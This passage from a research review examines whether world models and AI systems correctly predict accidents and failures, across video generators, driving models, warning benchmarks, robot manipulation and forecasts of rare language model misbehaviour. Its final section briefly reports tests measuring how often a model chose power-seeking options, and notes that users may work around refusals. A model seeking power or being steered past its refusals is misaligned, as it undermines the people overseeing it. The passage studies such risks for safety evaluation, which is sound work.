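This makes it hard to say what a good score would be. Suppose dropping frozen food into oil starts a fire one time in ten. A calibrated generator would show a fire in 10% of its videos, and a set of eight videos would include at least one fire 57% of the time. A generator that always showed a fire would succeed every time and rank higher, although it overstates the probability of a fire tenfold. The 14.7% for Veo 3.1 could therefore be too low, about right or too high, depending on how often the documented consequences really follow.

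The zeros are easier to interpret. The generators that produced them almost certainly show too little harm, though the benchmark cannot measure by how much. If the harmful consequences followed only 2% of the time on average, a calibrated generator making one video for each of 283 independent cases would have a 0.3% chance of showing none, and SkyReels-V2 had eight attempts at each case. Actions such as pouring water on burning magnesium presumably go wrong far more than 2% of the time.

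One possible reason generators underestimate danger is that they produce the most likely outcome far too often, as the dice and Galton board experiments showed. A generator that always did this would underestimate every danger with a probability below 50%, even if nothing in its training favored good outcomes.

Lai and colleagues wrote safe versions of 72 cases, each changing one condition, to test whether the better generators produce accidents because a scene is dangerous or at random. In the safe version of the frying case, for example, the food is thawed and dry. They compared only the pairs in which the generator kept the scene and showed the action both times. Veo 3.1 showed a qualifying hazard in 16 of 68 risky versions and two of the safe ones. Sora 2 did so in nine of 52 risky versions and one of the safe ones. The other four generators showed none in either version.

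Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 can therefore tell some dangerous conditions from safe ones, which is evidence of discrimination but not of calibration.

### Half a second before impact

Starting a prediction closer to an accident makes the true probability less uncertain. A driver might still brake two seconds before a crash, but half a second before, there is usually little anyone can do, so a good model should nearly always predict a collision.

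*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* applies this idea to 100 dashcam recordings of real collisions involving the car with the camera. The researchers started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. At each point, a model received one camera image and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. It then generated one video. People judged whether the video showed a collision, without knowing which model had made it.

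The study compared two existing models, Vista and GEM, with a new one that the researchers trained on both accident videos and routine driving. Vista and GEM produced more collisions when they started closer to the impact, but few from any starting point. For comparison, all three models also generated videos from 150 clips of driving without a collision. Fifty of these came from the same accident collection, MM-AU, and 100 from nuScenes, a collection of ordinary city driving.

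| Model | Collisions shown, 0.5 seconds before a real one | False collisions, MM-AU | False collisions, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | at most 1% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | at most 1% |
| Retrained model | 86% | 8% | at most 1% |

When the videos showed no crash, the most common reason was that the car with the camera left its expected path, for instance by stopping. It was also common for the gap between the vehicles never to close, because they moved at the same speed or the scene froze. Together these two patterns accounted for nearly two thirds of the scenes for both Vista and GEM. In other videos, the second vehicle swerved or vanished. In one recording, a van crosses the car's path and hits it. The van disappeared in Vista's version, and the car stopped in time in GEM's.

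Leaving the path is an especially troublesome error in planning. If a planner tries to simulate the car continuing but the video shows it braking, the planner would attribute the safe result to the wrong action.

The setup has two weaknesses that affect the comparison in opposite ways. A single image does not show how fast another vehicle is moving, so some crashes may have been less certain from the models' input than they look in the full recording. But the path continues past the moment of impact, so a sudden stop in it could reveal the crash, especially to a model trained on similar clips.

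A test with a real van avoids the second problem. The researchers pulled a pedestrian dummy across the van's route in six trials and recorded the van's camera images while a human drove. Afterwards, for ten moments in each trial, each world model generated one video of braking and one of driving on, and a formula scored both. Once the dummy had started to cross, braking scored better every time with the retrained model and 30% of the time with Vista. Before the crossing, when driving on was correct, it scored better 90% of the time with the retrained model and every time with Vista. All three of the retrained model's mistakes came at the last moment tested before the dummy moved, when braking would have been early but harmless.

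The improvement also helped in ordinary benchmark scenes. In 200 of them, two driving systems had proposed different paths, only one of which worked. The average driving score was 0.637 when Vista's videos were used to choose between the paths, 0.783 when the retrained model was used, and 0.959 with perfect choices.

The retrained model is clearly less optimistic than the other two, but its calibration is unknown because the researchers generated only one video per scene. Crashes also made up 41% of its training samples, far more than their share of normal driving.

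### Warning without being asked

People do not ask about dangers they have not noticed, so some researchers test whether a model warns them without being asked. These tests use multimodal models, which accept images or video as well as text.

*Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PaSBench, a benchmark of 416 scenarios based on safety books and government websites. Of these, 128 are sequences of one to four generated images, and 288 are written logs of someone's day. Each ends before any harm occurs. The tested model has instructions to act as a reminder assistant and must decide by itself whether to give a warning. Another model, GPT-4.1, judges whether the warning identifies the right risk.

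Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on images, identifying the risk 71% of the time, and it identified 64% on the text logs. Yuan and colleagues ran each scenario 16 times, and the model identified the risk in all 16 runs for 55% of the image scenarios and 45% of the text ones. If every image scenario had had the same 71% chance in each run, the model would have identified the risk in all 16 runs for only 0.4% of them. It therefore identified some risks reliably and others seldom or never, a difference that the average does not show.

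Every PaSBench scenario contains a risk, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. A model has to name the right risk, which limits the benefit of warning indiscriminately, but a model that listed every conceivable hazard in every scene could still do well.

The follow-up, *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), corrects this. It used 481 videos that lead to an accident and 259 in which nothing dangerous happens. The driving and home videos are real, while the hospital and factory videos are synthetic. Annotators marked the first frame in which the danger was visible and the frame in which the accident began. Every 0.3 seconds, the model received the last three seconds of video and its own notes on earlier events, and either issued a warning or did not.

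The benchmark counts successes at several levels of strictness. The most lenient accepts any warning given at least one second before the accident. A stricter one also requires the model's first warning to come after the danger becomes visible. The strictest also requires the model to name the right hazard. The table shows four of the 13 models, with results combined across the different kinds of video.

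| Model | Any warning in time | First warning at the right time | Right time and right hazard | Safe videos with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 31% | 20% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 28% | 14% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 19% | 12% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 11% | 3% | 12% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has an excellent score in the first column, but it also raised an alarm in most of the safe videos. Across all 13 models, the strictest success rate and the false alarm rate correlated at 0.64, so models that caught more accidents tended to raise more false alarms. Where less sensitive models missed an accident, the more sensitive ones mostly warned too early.

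Driving was the hardest setting. On ordinary driving clips, which lasted 36 seconds on average, Claude Opus 4.7 gave about 39 false warnings per clip, more than one a second. Its first warning came at the right time in only 6% of the comparable accident clips, compared with 56% of cases in the home and surveillance footage, where it raised false alarms in 23% of safe videos. Zhao and colleagues suggest that dangers at home look unusual, like an open flame, whereas traffic seconds before a crash looks much like ordinary traffic.

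Even the well-timed warnings often left little time to act. When the first warning came between the first sign of danger and the accident, the median lead time was 1.7 seconds, and 35% of these warnings came less than a second before the accident.

Requiring the first warning to come at the right time penalizes a model that warns constantly, because the part of an accident video before the danger appears serves as a safe control. Such a model would get a perfect score on the most lenient measure and close to zero on this one. However, annotators decided when the danger began, and they already knew how each video ended. A model that detected a slightly raised risk earlier would be marked wrong.

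The benchmark does not score a model's estimate that a situation is, say, 5% likely to end badly. Each response included a confidence figure with the decision, but the benchmark's measures do not use it. Comparing suitably defined probabilities with how often accidents followed would be a step towards testing calibration.

### How accident-only tests reward alarmism

Prompting alone can make a model look much better at spotting accidents. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sports to Safety*, collected 2,440 clips of sports accidents and 448 safe clips of the same sports. They cut the accident clips at the first sign of trouble and the safe clips at the most vigorous moment, then questioned models in two ways. A neutral prompt asked for a description of the situation and its most critical elements. A direct prompt asked whether there was any danger. One of the models, Doubao-Seed-1.8,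 gave these results:

| Prompt | Accident clips with a warning | Safe clips with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 59% | 13% |
| Direct | 88% | 88% |

The model caught far more accidents with the direct prompt than with the neutral one, but the direct prompt made its warnings useless because it warned just as often on the safe clips. With the neutral prompt, it could tell accident clips from safe ones. The direct prompt did increase the share of accident clips in which the model named the correct cause, from 27% to 40%.

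This is the forecaster's dilemma in a benchmark, since a developer who looked only at the accident clips would pick the direct prompt.

### Safe controls leave out the near misses

Adding safe clips to a benchmark exposes a model that always predicts an accident, but it does not show whether a model estimates the probability of an accident correctly in risky situations. Suppose a car pulls out in front of another on 1,000 occasions, and 50 of these end in a collision. A tester builds a benchmark from the 50 collisions and 50 clips of quiet roads. A model that predicts a collision every time a car pulls out would get a perfect score, although the true probability is 5%, because the benchmark leaves out the 950 near misses.

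Real benchmarks also lack controls in which a dangerous situation happened to end well. Zhao and colleagues reasonably removed safe videos with even a marginal sign of danger, because a mislabeled video would count as a false alarm for every model that noticed the danger. In the driving study, the safe clips from the accident collection show the time before anything unusual happened. The safe versions in *ICAT* remove the dangerous condition.

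A benchmark can include more hazards by testing every action that a car could take in recorded traffic. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) does this with recordings from two congested Californian freeways. Its world model predicts how nearby vehicles will move over the next two seconds for each action available to the car, such as braking or changing lanes. A program then labels an action dangerous if the predicted movements show that the car would collide, or would come within 1.5 seconds of colliding if the vehicles kept their current speeds.

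The researchers replayed the traffic in a simulator to find out what each action would have led to. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths until the car got in their way, after which a standard model of driver behavior controlled them. The test covered 19,383 possible actions from 250 episodes that were not in the world model's training data. For comparison, the researchers used a simple predictor that assumes every vehicle keeps its speed and direction.

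| Predictor | Collisions detected | Dangerous actions detected | False alarms on safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 91% | 93% | 10% |
| Constant speed and direction | 95% | 92% | 17% |

These results look far better than the video generators' results, but the task was easier. The world model received exact positions and speeds, and its training data included many deliberate mistakes and their consequences. The researchers also made it cautious by subtracting one second from every predicted time to collision. The simple predictor caught slightly more collisions because it raised more alarms. With its threshold set for the same 10% false-alarm rate, it would detect only 85% of dangerous actions.

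The researchers then used the predictions to drive the car in 500 replayed episodes. The same decision system crashed in 48.2% of episodes without predictions, 2.8% with the world model, and 1.8% with the simple predictor. The difference between the world model and the simple predictor could easily be due to chance. But the world model raised fewer false alarms. When a passenger asked the car to stop, the simple predictor labeled slowing down as dangerous, correctly or not, in 69% of decisions, compared with 37% for the world model. The car took 3.4 seconds to stop with the simple predictor and 1.8 seconds with the world model.

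The test includes ordinary actions and close calls as well as crashes, so a model cannot do well just by recognizing that traffic is busy. However, the test cannot measure calibration, because the world model makes a single prediction for each vehicle and gives no probabilities.

### Turning an alarm into a probability

An alarm that is only on or off can still lead to a failure probability, if the base rate is known. Let h be the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm, f the share of safe cases that do, and b the base rate. Then

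probability of failure after an alarm = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

The retrained driving model showed a collision in 86% of the scenes that led to one and in 8% of the safe clips from the same collection. If these rates held in use, the failure probabilities would be as follows:

| Base rate | After a predicted collision | After no predicted collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 0.15% |
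| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.015% |

A model with the same benchmark results could be right about half of its alarms or only one in 90. The benchmark does not determine which, because the researchers chose how many accident clips and safe clips to include.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain. Four false alarms in 50 clips (8%) are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 19%, so at a base rate of 1%, the probability of a collision after an alarm could be as low as 4% or as high as 21%. This probability also depends on which safe clips are used to measure the false alarm rate. On the ordinary city driving in nuScenes, where that rate is at most 1%, the probability would be at least 46%.

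## Experiments that compare successful and failing robot actions

Researchers can rerun a robot arm's task with different commands to see how the outcome changes, which they can't do with a dashcam recording of a crash. They take a recorded run in which the arm put an apple in a crate, change some of the commands, and run the new sequence from the same starting position. If the arm drops the apple, they have two action sequences that start from the same scene and end differently. They then give a world model the starting image with each sequence in turn, and it should predict success for the first and failure for the second.

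The two attempts in each pair look the same at the start, so a model can't tell them apart by recognizing a dangerous-looking scene, as it can in benchmarks that contrast crashes with uneventful driving. It has to use the action, as it must when a planner compares candidate actions. Altered actions that still succeed also provide the near misses that accident benchmarks lack.

### Six ways to spoil a task

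In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 configurations of video-generating world models on robot commands altered to introduce errors. The altered commands made the robot grip too weakly, let go too early, open its hand before the arm arrived, shake its arms during contact, tilt its wrists or overshoot the object. To weaken the grip, they halved the commands to the hand's joints from 40% of the way through the recording. Half of the configurations take text instead of motor commands, so they gave these a written description of the error, such as a robot trying to lift an apple with a force of only 0.1 newtons.

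The benchmark defines optimism as the share of failing actions for which a model predicts success. To measure it, another AI model compared seven late frames from two generated videos, one for the original commands and one for the spoiled commands. If most of these frames showed the object in roughly the same place or state in both videos, the prediction counted as optimistic.

| Model | Task completed, original commands | Optimism, spoiled commands |
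|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 51% |
| The same, after training on the test robot | 92% | 77% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18% | 87% |
| The same, after training on the test robot | 92% | 87% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100% | 64% |
| Happy Horse | 96% | 44% |
| Wan 2.1 | 58% | 13% |

The extra training on successful demonstrations made both DreamDojo models far better at showing a task done properly, but neither became less optimistic, and the smaller one became more optimistic. Before this training, the larger model was more optimistic than the smaller one.

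These figures measure how little a model's video changes when the commands change, which is not quite the same as optimism. If a model shows the same failure with the original and the spoiled commands, the two videos match and count as optimistic. That could easily have happened with the untrained DreamDojo models, which completed few tasks. Conversely, any large difference counts as a predicted failure, even a random glitch. The AI judge agreed with people on 88% of 294 videos, but for Happy Horse it found only a third of the cases that people considered optimistic, so that model's true figure is probably above 44%.

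Another problem is that Yang and colleagues assumed the spoiled commands would always fail and did not run them. The same six kinds of alteration are often harmless. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,680 altered sequences in a simulator, and only 484 failed. On its severity scale, 14% failed at 0.4 and 37% at 0.6. *MiraBench* used a severity of 0.5, but on different robots and with its own formulas, so these rates may not apply to it. Still, some of the predictions that *MiraBench* counted as optimistic could have been correct.

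### Running the altered actions

Xu and colleagues developed CureWM, a method that uses altered actions to retrain existing world models. It starts from a successful demonstration and applies one kind of alteration, beginning at a chosen moment. The commands before that moment stay the same. The method produces versions of several severities, runs each from the original starting state, and records whether the task succeeded. The world model then trains on the versions that failed and those that still succeeded, together with its earlier data. Its architecture and training objective do not change.

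Most of the tests used LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, and Cosmos Policy, a model that controls the robot and also predicts future images and a "value". In training, the value is zero for a failed run. For a successful run it is a reward that shrinks with the number of steps remaining. Xu and colleagues calculated four measures from it:

- Optimism is the share of failing actions with a predicted value above 0.5.
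- The false alarm rate is the share of successful actions with a predicted value of 0.5 or less.
- The value gap is the average value for successful actions minus the average for their failing partners.
- The area under the ROC curve measures how well the values rank successful actions above failing ones.

The training set contained 242 failures and 580 successes, all made by altering demonstrations from one group of tasks, LIBERO-Goal. The test set contained 484 failures and 1,196 successes made from other demonstrations of the same tasks. A baseline model received the same amount of extra training on only the official data.

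On this test set, optimism fell from 80% for the baseline to 30% with CureWM. Three other models trained with the same method had optimism rates of 38%, 41% and 43%, so the main result of 30% comes from the best of four models. The value gap rose from 0.003 to 0.282, and the area under the curve rose from 0.495 to 0.743. The baseline raised an alarm on 20% of the failing actions and 31% of the successful ones, so its alarms identified failures worse than chance. CureWM raised an alarm on 70% of the failing actions and 38% of the successful ones.

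The improvement came from three of the six kinds of alteration. The area under the curve rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips, from 0.57 to 0.78 for early releases and from 0.41 to 0.72 for tilted wrists, but hardly changed for the others. For tilted wrists, false alarms also rose, from 35% to 68%. When Xu and colleagues compared only actions with the same kind and severity of alteration, the average area still rose from 0.54 to 0.71, so the model had not simply learned which alterations usually fail.

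It is less clear how far the improvement extends to new situations. Most of the test demonstrations had appeared, unaltered, in the official training data. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations that had not, and there were three such demonstrations. Optimism on those failures fell from 28% to 11%. When Xu and colleagues left one kind of alteration out of training, the models still improved on weak grips and early releases. For tilted wrists, optimism fell slightly on one set of failures and rose from 58% to 70% on another.

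Better predictions did not make the robot better at its tasks. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, one version of the retraining raised the area under the curve for detecting failures from 0.63 to 0.84, but the robot opened a drawer in only 25 of 30 attempts, down from 28. With another version, it succeeded in 17. Using the predicted values to choose among candidate actions also brought no clear benefit.

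### Low optimism with no discrimination

Xu and colleagues also tested the retrained model on three groups of LIBERO tasks for which it had seen no altered actions.

| Tasks | Model | Optimism | False alarms | Value gap | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Baseline | 79.6% | 31.0% | 0.003 | 0.495 |
| Goal | CureWM | 30.2% | 38.0% | 0.282 | 0.743 |
| Spatial | Baseline | 64.0% | 36.3% | −0.011 | 0.522 |
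| Spatial | CureWM | 47.7% | 35.0% | 0.081 | 0.629 |
| Object | Baseline | 53.9% | 57.4% | 0.004 | 0.466 |
| Object | CureWM | 37.4% | 59.4% | 0.086 | 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | Baseline | 2.5% | 99.1% | −0.001 | 0.483 |
| LIBERO-10 | CureWM | 2.5% | 99.4% | 0.003 | 0.493 |

On LIBERO-10, the model predicted failure for nearly every action. It gave a value above 0.5 to only nine of the 359 failing actions and two of the 331 successful ones. Its optimism is therefore the best in the table, but its area under the curve is about what random guessing would achieve. Retraining did not cause the low values, because the released model already had an optimism of 2.5% on these tasks.

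This is probably because the value shrinks with distance from success. The discount factor is 0.99, so if it applies at every step, a certain success 69 steps away has a value of 0.5, and one 200 steps away has a value of 0.13. LIBERO-10 tasks are long and have several parts, so even a perfect value prediction for a successful action would often fall below the threshold.

A model can always reduce its optimism by lowering every prediction, and training can cause this. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a model with all the altered runs labeled as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the failures in the training data, its optimism was 10%, compared with 17% for the model trained on correct labels. But it gave successful actions an average value of only 0.15. On the test set, its optimism was 58%, and its value gap was 0.103, compared with the other model's 0.282.

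Optimism is therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. Both rates can still mislead if the threshold is a poor fit, as it was for LIBERO-10, so a study should also report a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, such as the area under the curve. Separate averages for successful and failing actions show whether a wider gap between them came from lower predictions for failures or higher predictions for successes.

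### Altered demonstrations or fresh failures

The obvious way to teach a model about failure is to run the robot and save the failed runs. Xu and colleagues ran the released policy 8,000 times, which produced 238 failures. They selected 140 of these and 140 failures from altered demonstrations, with the same number from each task. They trained one model on each set, adding the same 580 successful altered runs to both sets and using the same number of training steps.

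| Training data | Optimism | Average value, failing actions | Average value, successful actions | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With fresh failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With failures from altered demonstrations | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Fresh failures reduced optimism by 12 percentage points, but mostly by lowering the model's values for successful and failing actions alike. Failures from altered demonstrations lowered the values for failing actions and barely changed those for successful ones.

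A simple argument suggests why pairs might help. Suppose the training data contain only one action for each starting point. A predictor that ignores the action can then fit the data as well as one that uses it, because the starting point alone determines which outcome to predict. Now add a second action with the opposite outcome. A predictor that ignores the action has to give the same probability of success p to both, so its total logarithmic penalty for the pair is

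−ln p − ln(1 − p) ≥ 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39

with the minimum at p = 0.5. A predictor that uses the action can bring the penalty close to zero. Xu and colleagues prove this for a simplified training objective, which differs from the one that the real models use.

The experiment does not prove that pairing caused the difference. The test set consisted of demonstrations altered in the same ways and with the same severities as those in one of the two training sets, which gave the model trained on that set an advantage. Testing both models on new failures of the policy itself would have been fairer. The two training sets also differed in the timing and kinds of failures.

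### A cup and a physical arm

Xu and colleagues repeated the test on a physical robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down elsewhere. They used Ctrl-World, a world model that generates video and gives no value, so they had to score the images. Each altered action had a recorded failure, and the original had a recorded success. The score for a predicted final image was

score = distance to the recorded failure − distance to the recorded success

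and a positive score meant that the prediction looked more like the success. This needs recordings of both outcomes, so it can evaluate a model but can't warn a robot in advance.

In two rounds of testing with 15 failing actions each, 27 of the baseline's 30 predictions looked like successes, compared with 10 for CureWM and 12 for a second model trained the same way. In the first round, the average score fell from 0.184 to −0.027 for failing actions but only from 0.249 to 0.224 for successful ones, so the change was not simply a general shift toward predicting failure.

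People's judgments supported the improvement, but people saw success in fewer videos of failing actions than the image score had counted. Three people who had not worked on the project watched videos from the first round without knowing which model had made them. For the 15 failing actions, a majority saw a success in eight videos from the model before it learned from failures and in none from CureWM. The image score had counted 13 successes for the earlier model and six for CureWM. People also judged five videos of successful actions from each model, and recognized a success in three from the earlier model and all five from CureWM.

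The baseline trained on 31 recordings and CureWM on 145, so part of the difference could come from the amount of data. Adding only the 24 successful altered runs to the baseline left its optimism at 15 out of 15 in the first round, which suggests that the failures mattered.

But three of the four kinds of alteration that Xu and colleagues used on the arm (weak grips, early releases and slips) always made the task fail, so a model could do well by associating them with failure. Only tilting the wrist ever left the task successful. The test would have been harder if it had included weak grips that were just strong enough to succeed. Training on the cup also did not help with picking up a cube, although training on failures with the cube did.

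### Predicted and actual success rates

Some studies test whether a world model predicts the right number of failures, which is closer to measuring calibration. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 240 simulated runs by four robot policies, 96 of which had succeeded. They gave the recorded actions to two world models, Ctrl-World and their own DreamTrue. People then judged whether each generated video showed a success, without knowing which model had made it.

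| Model | Predicted success rate (actual rate 40.0%) | False successes among 144 failures | Missed successes among 96 | Average error across 24 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 45.4% | 26 | 13 | 12.9 points |
| DreamTrue | 40.4% | 12 | 11 | 7.1 points |

Ctrl-World overestimated success overall, while DreamTrue had almost no overall bias. DreamTrue was still wrong about 23 runs, with 12 false successes and 11 missed ones. These errors nearly canceled out in the total, but not within the groups of ten runs that shared a policy, task and setting.

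DreamTrue's training also used altered actions, but Li and colleagues did not run them. They trained a second model to detect visible defects in generated videos, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it, and rewarded the world model for avoiding them. On 160 altered actions, the share of videos with a defect in how the robot and objects interacted fell from 48% to 6%. A video without such defects can still show the wrong outcome, such as a cup staying in a weak grip when the real cup would have slipped. The comparison of success rates did not include DreamTrue before this training, so it can't show how much the training contributed.

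*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) was a harder test because the robot's policy reacted to the generated images, whereas Li and colleagues had fixed the actions in advance. An early error in the video could therefore change everything that followed. The main experiment covered seven world models, five policies and 20 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The researchers compared each model's runs with reference runs in a conventional simulator and labeled the stage at which each failed run went wrong, such as grasping or placing a block.

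The best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the real rates across policies. For failures at particular stages, no model's correlation was above 0.10, and the lowest was −0.12. Repeating the reference runs gave correlations of 0.94 for success rates and 0.90 for stages, so chance variation can't explain the models' low correlations. In one task, a policy that had to arrange blocks by size failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the real runs and while placing a block in 16%. In the runs generated by DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer who relied on them would try to fix placing instead of grasping.

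Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene that made a large difference to the success rate. They found 60 pairs of neighboring conditions that differed only in an object's position, orientation or size, and whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then re-estimated the rates with new runs. Across 420 combinations of a world model and a pair, the model understated the change in 400 (95.2%). For example, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change and four predicted an increase.

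This is strong evidence that the models respond too weakly to such changes, but it doesn't measure optimism, because a model that predicts 0% success in both conditions also understates the change. On LIBERO, for example, turning a book by ten degrees reduced success from 100% to 70%, and three models predicted 0% both before and after. In a task that begins with picking up a can of soup, between 18% and 36% of the real runs failed at that first grasp, depending on the policy, while DreamDojo showed that failure in 98% to 100% of its runs. DreamDojo was extremely pessimistic here, although the same family of models looked very optimistic in *MiraBench*.

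The choice of pairs also affects the 95.2%. Zhang and colleagues picked pairs of conditions between which actual success changed a lot, so the test was unlikely to reveal whether a model predicts large changes where there are none. The 420 comparisons are not independent, because they use the same 60 pairs for all seven models.

### From failed tasks to harm

Failure in these experiments usually means a dropped object or a missed grasp, which seldom hurts anyone. A run would still be labeled a success if the robot completed its task but caused harm on the way, for instance by knocking a knife off the table before putting the cup in the right place.

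The researchers' choice of alterations and severities also determines how often the altered actions fail. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the failure rate was 29% on LIBERO-Goal, 52% on LIBERO-10 and 76% for the first set of cup runs on the physical arm. Without alterations, the released policy failed in only 3% of its runs on LIBERO-Goal. The failure rate affects how often an alarm is correct. CureWM's alarm on LIBERO-Goal went off for 70% of failing actions and 38% of successful ones, so 43% of the actions that set it off in the test set failed. If those two rates stayed the same but only 3% of actions failed, about 5% of the actions that set off the alarm would be failures.

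Xu and colleagues do not treat the predicted values as calibrated probabilities, and a calibrated model would not necessarily have an optimism of zero. As with the frozen food in hot oil, an action that failed once need not fail every time. A calibrated video model would therefore sometimes show the cup staying in a weak grip, and each of those videos would count as optimistic. Simulators are more repeatable than physical robots, but some uncertainty remains. In the LIBERO tests, Cosmos Policy received only the next 16 commands, which do not always determine how a run will end.

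To test calibration, researchers would have to run each of many altered actions repeatedly, generate many predictions for each, and compare the actual and predicted failure rates. Zhang and colleagues came closest, with ten real and ten generated runs for every condition in their 60 pairs. But their scores for this test measure only the change in success between two conditions, so a model that overestimated the success rate by 40 percentage points in both would get a perfect score.

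## Forecasts of how often a language model will misbehave

A developer can test a new language model on thousands of queries before release, but the public may then send it billions, so behavior too rare to appear in the test can still appear every day in use. To decide whether to release the model, the developer needs forecasts for whole answers to the queries people will send. The methods for estimating the probability of a single specified output don't provide these forecasts.

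Researchers have tried two approaches. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measure how close each test query comes to producing a harmful answer and extrapolate from the worst queries. Williams and colleagues use a new model to regenerate the replies in past conversations and count the bad ones.

### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

An ordinary safety test takes one answer per query and marks it as harmful or harmless. A query that leads to a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts then looks almost the same as one that never does. Measuring each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behavior, reveals the difference. Jones and colleagues convert this probability into a score that rises with p:

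ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line by least squares:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, so a is negative. To find the score that only one query in n exceeds, set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Converting this score back into a probability gives exp(−exp(−Q(n))), the forecast for the worst of n queries.

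The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, under which ln S should be nearly straight far enough into the tail. They support this choice by analogy with how steadily language models improve with more training, but the main argument for it is that the forecasts work well.

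Suppose a test has 1,000 queries. The fitted line implies that 1% of queries have an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and 0.1% have one above 1 in 10,000. The corresponding scores are −2.63 and −2.22, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.51, so

Q(100,000) = −(11.51 − 19.52) / (−5.68) = −1.41

and the forecast is exp(−exp(1.41)), or about 1.7%.

| Number of queries | Forecast elicitation probability of the worst query |
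|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The forecast is very sensitive to small changes in the line. If the line had put the top 0.1% of queries at 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about 13 times lower.

Small probabilities can add up even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also use the line to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer, and the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

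To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a Claude model would answer with one particular harmful sentence, which takes only one run of the model to calculate. For the threshold forecasts, they used the probability of one key word in that sentence. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 or more. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest.

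| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have missed by factors of thousands.

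A model can word the same dangerous information in many ways, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled complete answers and searched each one for a key word. In three quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. In another test, they varied a model's instructions and measured how often it chose power-seeking or similar options in multiple-choice questions. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

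In all these tests, the large set of queries came from the same source as the small one and was at most about a thousand times its size. Jones and colleagues did not test forecasts for billions of queries, or for a deployment in which people adapt their queries to get around the model's refusals.

### Why the forecasts are usually too high

Jones and colleagues underestimated the worst query only 34% of the time. A forecast equal to the true Q(n) would be too low about 63% of the time, because the highest of n scores exceeds Q(n) that often. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the method's forecasts tend to be too high even if the tail is perfectly straight.

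The bias grows as the forecast extrapolates further. If the deployment is 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast is as high as the worst score would be in a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. This factor is 2.2 when the deployment is ten times as large as the test, and 9.6 when it is 1,000 times as large. If the line in the example were the true tail, the worst of 100,000 queries would typically have an elicitation probability of about 2.5%, but repeated tests of 1,000 queries would typically forecast about 5.9%.

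Part of the cause is that the method fits ln S as a function of the score, although the chance variation is in the scores. This variation tends to flatten the line, and a flatter line reaches a given value of ln S only at a higher score.

For a safety test, a forecast that is too high is better than one that is too low, but a tail that isn't straight can add to this upward bias or reverse it. If very high scores are more common than a straight line implies, the forecast will be lower. If scores have an upper limit, the line can predict scores above it. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, extrapolating from 5,000 conversations to 50,000 on five measures, including reply length and toxicity. The forecasts were too high on average for four measures and too low for the fifth.

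A rare group of bad queries can cause a much more serious underestimate. If a share ε of all queries belongs to the group, the chance that a test of m queries contains none of them but a deployment of N queries contains at least one is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

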